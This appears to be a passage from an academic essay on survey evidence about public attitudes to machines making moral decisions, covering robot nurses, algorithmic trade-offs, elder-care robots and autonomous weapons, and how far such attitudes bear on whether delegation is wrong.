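Later findings suggest that people's objections depend on what the machine does and how they expect it to decide. In Laakasuo and colleagues' experiments, people disapproved more of a robot nurse than of a human one when both used force, but rated them about equally when both respected the patient's refusal. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms to maximise some measured result and object to this when the trade-off is a moral one. Participants also objected to human employees trained to decide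 that way. If this expectation is the main cause of the objections, people might object less to a machine that followed a rule protecting each patient's refusal. The survey in which Americans preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to other people's also fits the idea that the machine's role matters, since explaining a judgement is closer to advising than to deciding.

A large 2017 European survey, which Laitinen and colleagues cite, found that 61% of people across the EU viewed robots and AI positively in general, but only 45% felt at least moderately comfortable with robots providing services or companionship to older or infirm people. Older people's acceptance depends partly on whether they have an alternative, such as help from a spouse, so someone who accepts a robot because no other help is available does not necessarily approve of it.

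Surveys of attitudes to moral delegation are good evidence about whether people will use a machine and what a hospital should explain before introducing one, but weaker evidence about whether delegation is wrong. Participants usually judge an imaginary case as onlookers, and their views may change as they get used to machines. Purves and colleagues point out that most people who recoil from autonomous weapons feel nothing similar about driverless cars, although a car may also have to choose whom to hit. Surveys can't show whether this reflects a real moral difference or an inconsistency.

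Attitudes matter more directly to respect, because what counts as an insult depends partly on what people take an act to mean. Sparrow cites surveys of public feeling to support his claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. Skerker and colleagues reply that such data are relevant but should be examined critically before anyone treats them as decisive. Poison gas and napalm cause needless suffering whatever the public thinks of them, but a reliable autonomous weapon need not. If people stopped seeing a machine's attack as contemptuous, this part of Sparrow's case would weaken.
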